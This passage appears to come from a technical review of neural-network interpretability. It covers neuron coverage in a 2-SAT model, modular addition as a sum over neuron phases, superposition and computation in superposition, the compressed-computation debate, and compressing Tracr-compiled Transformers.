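The OR-only description also passes the rest of the check, because its lists include all 32 assignments. According to these lists, a subset of 21 neurons would cover all 32. Half of the assignments appear on only one list, and the rest appear on two to four. FFFTF, for example, is listed only for neuron 495. If the lists are right, removing that neuron should make the model fail on formulas that have FFFTF as their only solution.

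The decision trees fail the check. Besides the two assignments that they miss altogether, they contain a subtler gap. Take the six clauses

(x₁ or x₄), (not x₁ or not x₄), (x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₂ or not x₃), (not x₂ or not x₅),

and add any four clauses that contain x₂ without "not". The only solutions are TTFFF and FTFTF. The tree for neuron 36 predicts "on" if TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not. The tree for neuron 150 has the opposite rule. Each solution therefore cancels the neuron for the other one, and all 34 trees predict "off" for a formula with two solutions.

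These results concern the descriptions, and the neurons themselves can behave differently. The model's high accuracy suggests that its real coverage is close to complete, but this has not been proved. Palumbo and colleagues found that, for every assignment, some neuron raises the "satisfiable" logit by an average of at least 2.9 across the formulas that the assignment satisfies. For every such neuron, however, they also found formulas that the assignment satisfies but that do not activate the neuron enough.

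An activation slightly above 2 is enough to guarantee the answer "satisfiable", because the logit for that answer is less than 6 below zero before the neurons contribute, and the output coefficients all exceed 2.9. Neuron 10 averages only about 1.5 on formulas that TFFFF satisfies, so other neurons must often contribute too. This is why amplification mattered in the substitution experiment. Without it, the model's answer changed on about 25% of formulas for the trees and 14% for the OR-only lists.

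Coverage does not make the layer task complete in the exact sense. In the idealised layer, each assignment has one neuron, which outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. For a weighted sum of these outputs to equal 1 for every satisfiable formula and 0 for the rest, the TTFFF and FTFTF neurons would each need a weight of 1, because each assignment is the only solution to some formula. The formula above has both solutions, so its sum would be 2. This does not matter for a classifier, because any value clearly above zero leads to the same answer.

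### Neurons as sample points of an integral

A network that adds numbers has to choose among many answers, so its MLP has to score each candidate answer c, rather than just have some neuron fire. In the Fourier account, this score is cos(w(a + b − c)). *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how the MLP computes it in a one-layer Transformer that adds modulo 59. The attention weights in this model are fixed, so attention treats a and b identically and the MLP has to do all of the non-linear computation.

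Consider the neurons with one frequency. Because attention treats a and b alike, both waves in a neuron's input have the same phase, φ, and the neuron computes

ReLU(cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ)) = ReLU(2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)).

Each neuron's output coefficient for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc − 2φ). The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron in the group, so its size can be taken outside the sum. Its sign does not matter, because shifting φ by half a turn reverses the sign of cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ) and leaves cos(wc − 2φ) unchanged.

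What remains is a sum over neurons with different phases. If the phases are spread around the circle, and each neuron's weight is proportional to the gap it fills, the sum approximates

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ, taken over a full turn.

To evaluate it, measure each phase from w(a + b)/2 by setting θ = φ − w(a + b)/2. The ReLU is then cos θ for θ between −π/2 and π/2, and zero elsewhere. The other factor becomes cos(w(a + b − c) + 2θ), which expands into

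cos(w(a + b − c)) cos 2θ − sin(w(a + b − c)) sin 2θ.

The sine term cancels, because its contributions at θ and −θ are opposite. The integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2 is 2/3, so the result is

(2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the required score. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve.

Twelve neurons already come fairly close. Suppose their phases are 30 degrees apart and one of them lies exactly at w(a + b)/2. For the correct answer, the contributions are:

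| Phase, measured from w(a + b)/2 | Activation | Output weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.87 each | 0.50 | 0.43 each |
| 60° and −60° | 0.50 each | −0.50 | −0.25 each |
| The other seven | 0 | varies | 0 |

The products add up to 1.37. Multiplying this sum by the spacing, 0.524 radians, gives 0.715, 7% above the exact value of 0.667. If all the phases shift by 15 degrees, the result is 0.641, 4% too low. With 128 evenly spaced neurons, the error would be below 0.1%.

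The trained model is less regular than that. It has four main frequencies, and the output phases are almost exactly double the input phases, as the derivation requires. But for frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049. The two are about equal, as they would be for points scattered at random around a circle, so the phases are well spread but not evenly spaced.

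The study measured the approximation error by trying every input, and also derived an upper bound on it from the weights alone. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. The bound is the sum of these maximum errors over all the neurons, with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
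|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Upper bound from the weights | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The measured errors are good evidence for the integral account. With this many neurons, random phases and equal weights would typically give an error of around 30%, so the trained weights or the arrangement of the phases must make up for much of the unevenness. The bounds are much looser because they ignore cancellation between rectangles that are too high and those that are too low. They are still useful because a bound below 100% shows that the sum is closer to the integral than a constant output of zero would be, and computing it does not require running the model.

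The pattern also holds in most of the study's other models. Of 151 random starts, 100 produced models in which each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. These 100 models have 358 main frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of those frequencies.

One weakness of the scheme is the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which shrinks the contribution of a whole group of neurons at once. For some pairs it falls to 0.03, and that frequency then provides almost no information about the answer. Other frequencies can compensate, but most of the neurons also contain a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds roughly −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits. When cos(w(a − b)/2) is near zero, cos(w(a − b)) is near −1, so this wave raises the logit of the correct answer when the main contribution is weak. As a result, the plain score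 cos(w(a + b − c)) explains 98% of the variance in the logits, while the version with the shrinking factor explains only 86%.

The layer is therefore task complete to a good approximation, at the frequencies it uses. It could also support functions that the output does not use. For instance, output weights proportional to cos(4φ) would extract a wave in a + b at twice the frequency, with a fifth of the strength. The layer cannot be input complete, because 512 neurons and a constant span at most 513 of the 3,481 dimensions.

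### A three-dimensional core

The modular-addition results suggest that a network may need far fewer dimensions than it has. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) directly measures how many it needs, starting with a simpler task. Three one-layer Transformers, trained from different random starts, learned to predict the next symbol in a four-symbol Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it.

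The method looks for directions in a model's 64-dimensional hidden state that vary across inputs and also affect the output. It multiplies a matrix of mean-subtracted activations by a matrix of derivatives measuring how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. The largest singular values of the product identify these directions, and their span is a candidate for what the paper calls an algorithmic core. Two ablations test the candidate. Deleting everything outside the core should leave accuracy intact, and deleting the core should reduce accuracy to chance.

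In all three models, a three-dimensional core passed both tests. The rank test shows why three is a natural size for the core. The functions of the current symbol form a four-dimensional space, with one dimension for each symbol, and the constant accounts for one of these dimensions. The core is therefore complete for the current symbol, provided that the four symbols give four points that do not lie in a plane. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule for how the core's coordinates change from one symbol to the next. The rule's eigenvalues, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates, closely match the three non-trivial eigenvalues of the Markov chain.

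The cores of the three models occupy almost perpendicular subspaces, with an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. This is roughly the overlap expected by chance, since two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by about 0.05 on average. Yet a linear change of coordinates aligns the cores' contents with correlations near 0.99, so the models represent nearly the same information in different subspaces.

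This is strong evidence that three dimensions of the hidden state are enough, but it doesn't show that three neurons are. Each model's MLP has 256 neurons, and the core is a set of directions in the 64-dimensional state, so any number of neurons could contribute to each direction.

The number of dimensions that a model uses can also grow during training. Schiffman trained two-layer Transformers to add modulo 53 and found cores of about 15 dimensions soon after the models began to generalise. With continued weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew to about 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but more had to be removed before accuracy fell to chance, so the extra dimensions held redundant copies of the computation. When weight decay stopped after generalisation, the cores stayed compact.

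A penalty on squared weights can make a representation larger, because spreading amplitude over more frequencies reduces the total penalty. If two frequencies are equally useful, using one with amplitude 1 gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while using both with amplitude ½ gives ¼ + ¼ = ½. The paper extends this argument to all 26 frequencies available modulo 53 and shows that the penalty is smallest when the model uses every one of them, if the frequencies occupy separate directions. The late models came close to using all 26. Each frequency takes two dimensions, and 26 × 2 plus a constant makes 53, the dimension of the space of all functions of a + b modulo 53, so these models had become nearly complete for functions of the answer. The task doesn't require this, so a nearly complete basis can be a side effect of long training with weight decay.

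### A complete layer built by hand

Input completeness for a whole task is easy to arrange when the task has few inputs. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its left neighbour l, its own value x and its right neighbour r. There are only eight possible neighbourhoods (l, x, r), and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

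Eight ReLU neurons can detect the eight neighbourhoods separately. For the neighbourhood 101, the neuron is

ReLU(l − x + r − 1),

which outputs 1 for l = 1, x = 0, r = 1 and 0 for the other seven. In general, each neuron counts how many of the three cells match its pattern and subtracts 2. The activation matrix then has a single 1 in each row and column, so its rank is 8 and the layer is input complete. To carry out a rule, the output adds up the neurons for the neighbourhoods to which the rule assigns 1. Rule 110, a much-studied example, uses the neurons for 110, 101, 011, 010 and 001.

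The construction proves that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and there is good reason to doubt that it would in a network trained on a single rule. Three neurons are enough for rule 110:

ReLU(x + r) − ReLU(x + r − 1) − ReLU(l + x + r − 2).

The first two terms give 1 if x or r is 1, and the third subtracts 1 when all three cells are 1. Together with a constant, these neurons span only four of the eight dimensions. A network could reach perfect accuracy this way, and nothing in the task would favour a complete layer.

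If a network is instead trained on all 256 rules at once, with a separate linear output for each, and fits them all exactly, the layer must be input complete, because the rules together span every function of the neighbourhood. It still need not contain the eight detectors. For example, seven neurons of the form ReLU(4l + 2x + r − k), with k from 0 to 6, are also complete when combined with a constant, and most of them respond to several neighbourhoods. An experiment should therefore compute the rank of the trained layer and, separately, check whether each neuron fires on only one neighbourhood.

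The four cases support different kinds of completeness, and only the constructed layer has all three:

| Case | Coverage | Task completeness | Input completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-SAT neurons | Exact for the OR-only description, probably near-complete in the model | Enough for a correct decision on 99.76% of test formulas | Impossible with 512 neurons and hundreds of millions of formulas |
| Addition modulo 59 | Yes if phases are well spread, but weak at one frequency for some pairs | Approximate, with errors of 3% to 5% | Impossible, at most 513 of 3,481 dimensions |
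| Markov-chain hidden state | Does not apply, because the core consists of directions rather than neurons | Yes, according to ablation in three models | For the current symbol only |
| Cellular automaton, built by hand | Yes | Yes, for all 256 rules | Yes, by construction |

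## When can a layer hold or compute more features than it has neurons?

The rank test limits what a layer can produce exactly, so if a layer handles more independent features than it has neurons, its output must either contain some error or pass through another non-linear step. How well this works depends mainly on how many features are active at once. Storing existing features this way is much easier than computing new ones. For computation, there is also a wide gap between what researchers have proved possible and what they have found in trained networks.

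### Storing five features in two dimensions

The standard model of storage comes from Elhage and colleagues. A matrix W compresses the values f of d features into a vector h with only m numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, decodes them:

h = Wf and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, so Wᵀh contains the dot product of h with each direction. A negative bias b subtracts a little from each product, which removes small overlaps. Training adjusts W and b to bring f′ close to f, with more weight on the more important features.

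In one experiment, a model had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

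The two features in an opposite pair share a single axis, where one raises h and the other lowers it. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both are active. The ReLU is essential. Shi and colleagues show that as two features in one dimension become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of their variance, while any linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each.

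The pentagon is less tidy, because neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart and overlap slightly. Suppose each direction has length 1.20 and each bias is −0.45, which makes the output exact when one feature is active with value 1. The model then gives these outputs:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
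| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two neighbouring features are active together, both come out too large but are still recognisable. If features 1 and 3 are active together, the model outputs zero for both and wrongly gives a positive value to feature 2, whose direction lies between them. A feature that is active alone is also distorted if its value is not 1. For example, 0.5 comes out as 0.28, because the bias subtracts the same amount from every value.

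If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. If the features are equally important, always 0 or 1, and each active less than about a quarter of the time, this pentagon has a lower squared error than storing two features perfectly and guessing a constant for the rest. Which features occur together also matters. If features 1 and 3 were rare but always occurred together, the model would fail whenever they were active, and its error would be lower if they were neighbours.

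*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats dimensions as a budget, and analyses how a model should divide it among features according to how much each reduces the loss. A feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 0.4, for a total of 2, the number of dimensions. In the arrangement with two opposite pairs, four features have a capacity of 0.5 each and the fifth has none, so the total is also 2.

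Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how Transformers train, quotes a standard result that 8 ln(M)/ε² dimensions are enough for M unit vectors whose dot products with each other are all at most ε in size. With ε = 0.1, about 11,000 dimensions are enough for a million features and about 16,600 for a billion, so a thousand times as many features take only about 50% more dimensions. But the overlaps add up, and ten active features that each overlap by 0.1 with an inactive one could make it look fully active.

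The toy model only stores and retrieves features, so it does not reduce the number of neurons needed for computation. Its vector h has no activation function, and the ReLU that follows has one unit per feature. Elhage et al. did find that other small models can compute the absolute values of features in superposition.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

A count of the functions a layer computes should include only those that are not weighted sums of the others, since weighted sums of just two neurons already give infinitely many functions. By this standard, the modular-addition model from Nanda's team does not compute its 113 logits in superposition, because they depend almost entirely on ten directions in a layer of 512 neurons.

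The best-studied example that does need many independent functions is the logical AND of every pair of inputs. If xᵢ and xⱼ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron computes their AND:

ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1).

One neuron can compute the AND of two binary inputs, outputting 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A hundred inputs have 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, so using one neuron per pair takes 4,950 neurons. The 4,950 ANDs are linearly independent, since for each pair there is a setting of the inputs where only that pair's AND is 1. Linear combinations of 1,000 neurons and a constant span at most 1,001 dimensions, so they cannot produce all the ANDs exactly.

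A layer can approximate more features than it has neurons if few inputs are active at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer in which each neuron has a bias of −1 and is connected to a random group of inputs. A neuron whose group contains inputs 3, 17, 42 and 88 computes ReLU(x₃ + x₁₇ + x₄₂ + x₈₈ − 1), so it fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose groups contain both inputs i and j gives an estimate of their AND.

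Suppose each group includes each input with probability 0.1. The neurons shared by i and j then behave as follows:

| Active inputs | Output of the neurons that i and j share | Typical average | Correct AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| i and j | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i and another input, k | 1 in the tenth of them that also contain k, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two other inputs, k and l | 1 in the hundredth that contain both, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
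| i, j and k | 2 in the tenth that also contain k, otherwise 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

The averages are reliable only if i and j share enough neurons. With 1,000 neurons they share about ten, so for some combinations of inputs the average will be badly wrong by chance. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, each pair shares about 100. If at most two inputs are active, comparing each average with ½ will then almost certainly give the right answer for all 50 million pairs, whereas using one neuron per AND would require 50 million neurons.

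Sparsity makes this possible. If 30 of the 10,000 inputs were active, the average group would contain three of them, most neurons would fire regardless of which inputs were active, and the averages would carry little information about any particular pair.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hänni and colleagues say that a layer represents a feature with error ε if some weighted sum of its activations, plus a constant, is within ε of the feature's value on every allowed input. They need this strict definition because features that are only linearly separable may be useless for further computation. For some pairs of such features, no MLP layer can make their AND linearly separable.

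In the group construction, the typical error is the connection probability p, and a pair of inputs shares about np² of the n neurons. To keep this number from falling to zero, p must be slightly above 1/√n. The error is then around 1/√n, so an error of ε requires about 1/ε² neurons, multiplied by powers of log m to keep the error that small for every pair of the m inputs.

The problem is harder if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Each neuron then has to read its group from a compressed vector, and the small errors from many inputs add up. Hänni and colleagues' theorem for this case gives a width proportional to √m/ε², again apart from powers of log m. (The paper's abstract states a weaker figure, m^⅔.)

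In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) instead consider a single architecture that can compute any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs, in order, by changing only its parameters. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists. Similarly, 100 inputs can be arranged in 100! orders, so a network that can be set to produce any of them needs at least log₂(100!), or about 525, bits of parameters.

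To compute a list of ANDs, a network's parameters must hold a number of bits that grows in proportion to m′ log m′. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and a network with n neurons per layer has about n² parameters, then n must be at least proportional to √(m′ log m′). The bit requirement applies whatever the activation function or connections, even if the network may make some errors. Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to the minimum size.

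| Task | Main assumptions | Neurons, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features | Few active at once | log m′ is enough |
| Compute all pairs of m inputs, each supplied separately (Hänni and colleagues) | Fixed limit on active inputs, error ε | (log m)⁸/ε² is enough |
| Compute all pairs of m inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | Same, with a specially chosen input code | √m/ε², times powers of log m, is enough |
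| Compute any list of m′ pairs (Adler and Shavit) | Fixed limit on active inputs, several layers, exact results | √m′ log m′ is enough |
| Same task, lower bound (Adler and Shavit) | Holds even with at most two active inputs; fixed bits per parameter | At least √(m′ log m′) |

Under these assumptions, doubling the number of neurons can roughly quadruple the number of features a network computes. The number of features it can store grows faster, increasing exponentially with the number of neurons.

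With m inputs there are about m²/2 pairs, so Adler and Shavit's formula would require more than m/2 neurons, well above the √m in the bounds for all pairs. Their lower limit doesn't apply here because computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the network doesn't have to store which pairs to compute. Whoever extracts an AND must also already know which neurons to average. Adler and Shavit make a similar point about an earlier version of the construction, which outperforms their bound because it keeps its inputs and outputs out of superposition.

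These formulas describe growth and are poor estimates of actual size. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. The example with 10,000 neurons did much better than such a guarantee, but it allowed only two active inputs and fairly large errors. Errors also build up if one such layer feeds another, so Hänni and colleagues add layers to correct them.

The main limitation of the constructions is that they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Hänni and colleagues give some reason to think it could, by proving that a wide enough layer with random weights already represents every pairwise AND with small error. However, their result also means that a linear probe on a trained layer can find an AND that training did not put there.

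Better evidence comes from the weights of trained networks. One of Adler and Shavit's techniques gives each output its own group of neurons, which can share neurons with other groups, and routes the relevant inputs to that group. They report that later work by Adler and others found this pattern in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. According to Shi and colleagues, those networks had two layers and were trained on sparse pairwise ANDs, and Adler and others identified the pattern from the signs of the weights.

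### The compressed-computation dispute

Braun and others proposed a trained example in 2025. Their "compressed computation" model must compute the ReLU of each of its 100 inputs with only 50 ReLU neurons. Most inputs are zero at any time, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1.

With 100 inputs and 50 neurons, the naive solution is to compute ReLU perfectly for 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. An ignored input is positive half the time it is active, and its mean squared error is ⅓ when positive and zero otherwise, so it averages ⅙. Since half the inputs are ignored, the naive solution has a loss of 0.0833 per active input. The trained model had a lower loss, apparently because it was computing more ReLU functions than it had neurons.

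In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The original model uses fixed random directions to convert the 100 inputs into a 1,000-dimensional vector. A residual connection carries this vector past the neurons, and the same directions convert the result back. The target is x + ReLU(x), on the assumption that the residual connection supplies the x.

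The random directions are not exactly perpendicular, however. Their dot products are typically about 0.03, so the residual connection returns each input with a little of the others mixed in. The neurons are therefore trained on

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix of these small overlaps. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target and reproduced the original results.

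In the decisive control, they set M to zero, and the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. Mixing might only have helped training find a good solution, so they also took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level. In another experiment with random M, the loss fell as the typical size of M's entries grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further.

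Mixing matters so much because, without it, sharing neurons cannot beat the naive solution on inputs with a single active feature. If that feature has size v, where v is positive, the neurons' activations are proportional to v because they have no biases. The outputs for the 100 possible features then form v times a 100 × 100 matrix, whose rank is at most 50 because everything passes through 50 neurons. Without mixing, the target is v times the identity matrix. No matrix of rank 50 or less can approximate the identity with a total squared error below 50, and the naive solution already achieves 50.

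With mixing, the target becomes the identity plus M, and its singular values are no longer all 1. The network can reproduce the 50 largest and leave out the others, which are now smaller, so the error falls. Bhagat and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, since their networks fully represented only about the top 50 singular directions and mostly ignored the rest. If M is too large, the mixing term adds error, because the neurons also have to reproduce it when the inputs are negative.

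Some uncertainty remains about the original model. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from M alone, and their loss was lower than the naive loss but not lower than the trained network's. Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single training runs and have no error bars. Even so, the control with M = 0 is strong evidence that the original loss advantage does not come from computing 100 ReLU functions.

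### Why a different loss changes the result

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) accept this criticism of the original model. (Heimersheim also co-wrote both earlier papers.) They removed the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x), and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss). On average, two of the 100 inputs were active. Their network's L⁴ loss was about 28 times lower than that of the naive solution.

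In the key control, the team trained the same architecture on the same clean target with squared error, or L² loss. The model learned the naive solution, so mixing cannot explain the difference. The difference also does not depend on an exponent of exactly four. To measure how unevenly the error was spread over the 100 features, the team divided its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 under L², and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

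An idealised calculation shows why the exponent matters. Take the 100 inputs that have one active feature with value 1, and compare the naive solution with a sharing solution that spreads its leakage perfectly evenly and scales its output to minimise L⁴ loss:

| | Naive solution | Sharing solution |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the active feature | 0 for half the features, 1 for the rest | 0.18 for every feature |
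| Error on each inactive feature | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total squared error | 50 | 71 |
| Total fourth power of the error | 50 | 0.56 |

Sharing neurons replaces 50 large errors with 10,000 small ones, which increases the loss under squared error but greatly reduces it under the fourth power. The calculation also predicts that the network should output 0.82 of an active feature's value, because shrinking every output reduces the leakage. The trained network output about 0.81.

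The claim that the network learns all 100 features about equally well is based on each feature's error only in samples where that feature is positive, which leaves out most of the leakage into features that should be zero. A network of this kind probably has a higher total squared error than the naive one. It counts as computing 100 functions only if we accept many small errors, which the theorems also allow.

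### The code inside the L⁴ network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the trained network does this. Each feature connects to between five and seven neurons with large positive input weights (about 0.34) and to all the others with slightly negative weights (about −0.02). The strongly connected neurons act as the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

If feature 1 is active with value 0.8, the neurons in its codeword fire and the rest stay silent. If feature 2 is also active with value −0.8, the inputs cancel at any neuron the two codewords share, so that neuron is silent too. Feature 1's other neurons still fire, so its output shrinks but does not vanish. Small overlaps between codewords are important because they limit this loss.

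To check that the codeword identifies the feature, the team took the activations produced by one feature and placed them on another feature's neurons. They tested every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the second feature's output was always the strongest. This shows that which neurons are active matters more than their exact activations. The test provides weaker evidence about how accurately the network computes each ReLU.

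A stronger test was to rebuild the network from its description. The rebuilt network kept the codewords, but its input weights took only two values, one for neurons in a codeword and one for the rest. Its output weights were a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. The rebuilt network had only three adjustable numbers besides the codewords, and its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

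The particular codewords hardly matter. Random codewords of five neurons gave 1.90 times the trained network's loss, but giving every neuron the same number of codewords and rearranging them to reduce overlaps lowered this to 1.12 times. No designed network matched the original, so something in the trained weights remains unexplained. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in weights within codewords. But the best weights vary almost as much when every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

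The random groups in Hänni and colleagues' construction look much like these codewords, although the construction computes ANDs of inputs that are 0 or 1, while the codewords are used to compute ReLUs of continuous inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also describe similar binary codes in work by Gibson, whose network only has to identify which inputs are active. Networks trained on two related tasks learned similar codes, so the codes are less likely to be a quirk of one setup.

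The solution may also extend to larger networks. With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the error was again spread fairly evenly, with a ratio of 0.06, but the team did not check for codewords at that size. All these networks have a single hidden layer and independent features. Transformers on algorithmic tasks usually train with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability of the correct answer. These experiments do not show whether cross-entropy encourages sharing, as L⁴ does, or discourages it, as L² does.

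### Neurons that mix features for other reasons

The neurons in the L⁴ network are polysemantic because 100 features have to share 50 neurons. Neurons can also mix features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, as in the rotated two-neuron example near the beginning.

Random initialisation can have the same effect. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 100 features, and each feature ends up on the neuron that started with the strongest connection to it. Any two features have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. There are 4,950 pairs of features, so about five pairs will share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons remain free. Even with 10,000 neurons, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron is about a half.

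*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and others that a constant fraction of these collisions can produce polysemantic neurons. The features that share a neuron by accident should differ between training runs, because each new random initialisation pairs up different features.

A neuron can also match several patterns whose directions are perpendicular to each other. If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, a neuron with input weights u + v receives an input of 1 from either pattern alone. Tian and colleagues show such neurons in two small Pythia language models and call the effect "pattern superposition". One neuron fires on both "Every morning" and "In the realm of physics".

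This neuron alone cannot tell the two phrases apart, but adding a second neuron that responds only to u would be enough. We cannot tell from the examples whether this happens in Pythia, because they show what activates single neurons, not what the whole layer can distinguish. They are also selected cases, so they do not indicate how common such neurons are.

Retraining the same model with a wider layer could help tell these causes apart. Mixing that comes from a shortage of neurons should become unnecessary once there is a neuron for every feature. Accidental collisions should become rarer in proportion to the width, but would disappear only when neurons far outnumber features. There is no particular reason to expect extra width to change a rotated representation or a neuron that matches perpendicular patterns.

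## What happens when the model is made narrower?

If features share dimensions because a model has too few of them, a narrower model should show more sharing. A Transformer can be narrow in its residual stream or in its MLP layers, and most of the evidence concerns the residual stream. Researchers have compressed the residual stream in models that reverse and sort short lists, and found no clear case of a model representing more features than it has dimensions. There is less evidence about neurons, and it comes mostly from networks without attention.

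### Counting effective features

Comparing widths requires an estimate of how many features a layer represents. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtain one with a sparse autoencoder, so they don't need to know the features in advance. Its latents, the learned units that together rebuild a layer's activations, are never negative. For an activation vector x with N numbers, training minimises

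‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where x′ is the rebuilt vector, zᵢ is the value of latent i, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps most latents at zero.

The team adds up each latent's values over many inputs and divides by the total for all latents. The result, pᵢ, is that feature's share of the total activation. The number of effective features is

F = exp(H(p)), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

is the entropy of the shares. Dividing F by N gives the number of effective features per dimension, and the team counts a ratio above 1 as superposition.

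Suppose the autoencoder finds four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, so F = e^0.94 ≈ 2.56. The ratio of F to the number of dimensions is 0.85 for a three-dimensional layer and 1.28 for a two-dimensional one. Four equal shares would give F = 4, the maximum for four features.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem, but this interpretation is doubtful. The theorem limits how short the average code for a symbol can be, and common symbols get shorter codes. But four features that vary independently need four dimensions if weighted sums are to recover them all exactly, however small some of the shares are. The three-dimensional layer in the example has more features than dimensions, so it is in superposition under the older definition, even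 though its ratio is below 1.

The ratio can also be too high. Most autoencoders allow only positive latents, a restriction that *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists among the properties that make their results hard to determine. If one dimension holds a quantity that is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, the autoencoder needs one latent for each sign. Each latent has a share of 0.5, so F and the ratio are both 2, although the layer holds only one quantity.

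To validate the measure, the team trained 100 toy models of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced, each with 20 features and five dimensions. The autoencoder estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the models' weights. This is good evidence that the measure ranks such layers correctly. But the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were doubled, so it is weak evidence that 1 is the right dividing line. The paper generally recommends comparing networks under identical settings rather than taking the counts literally.

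### Compiling a program into a Transformer

Compression is easiest to study in a Transformer whose features are already known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into Transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in a language called RASP. Instructions that change each value separately become MLP layers, and instructions that move information between positions become attention heads.

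The sorting program, for example, counts how many numbers in the list are smaller than each number and uses that count as the number's new position. For the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the 3 goes last, the 1 first and the 2 in the middle. One attention layer and one MLP layer do the counting, and a second attention layer moves the numbers.

Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others. A variable with five possible values can take up five dimensions, with one set to 1 and the rest to 0. This makes the model easy to interpret, but it uses more dimensions than it needs.

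Lindner and colleagues then compressed the stream with a single matrix W. Each layer takes its input through the transpose of W, which expands the stream's d numbers to the original D, and adds its result to the stream through W, which reduces D numbers to d. The team froze all the other weights and trained W to make the compressed model match the original model's answers and its activations after each layer. The MLP layers keep all their neurons, so this experiment narrows only the channel between layers.

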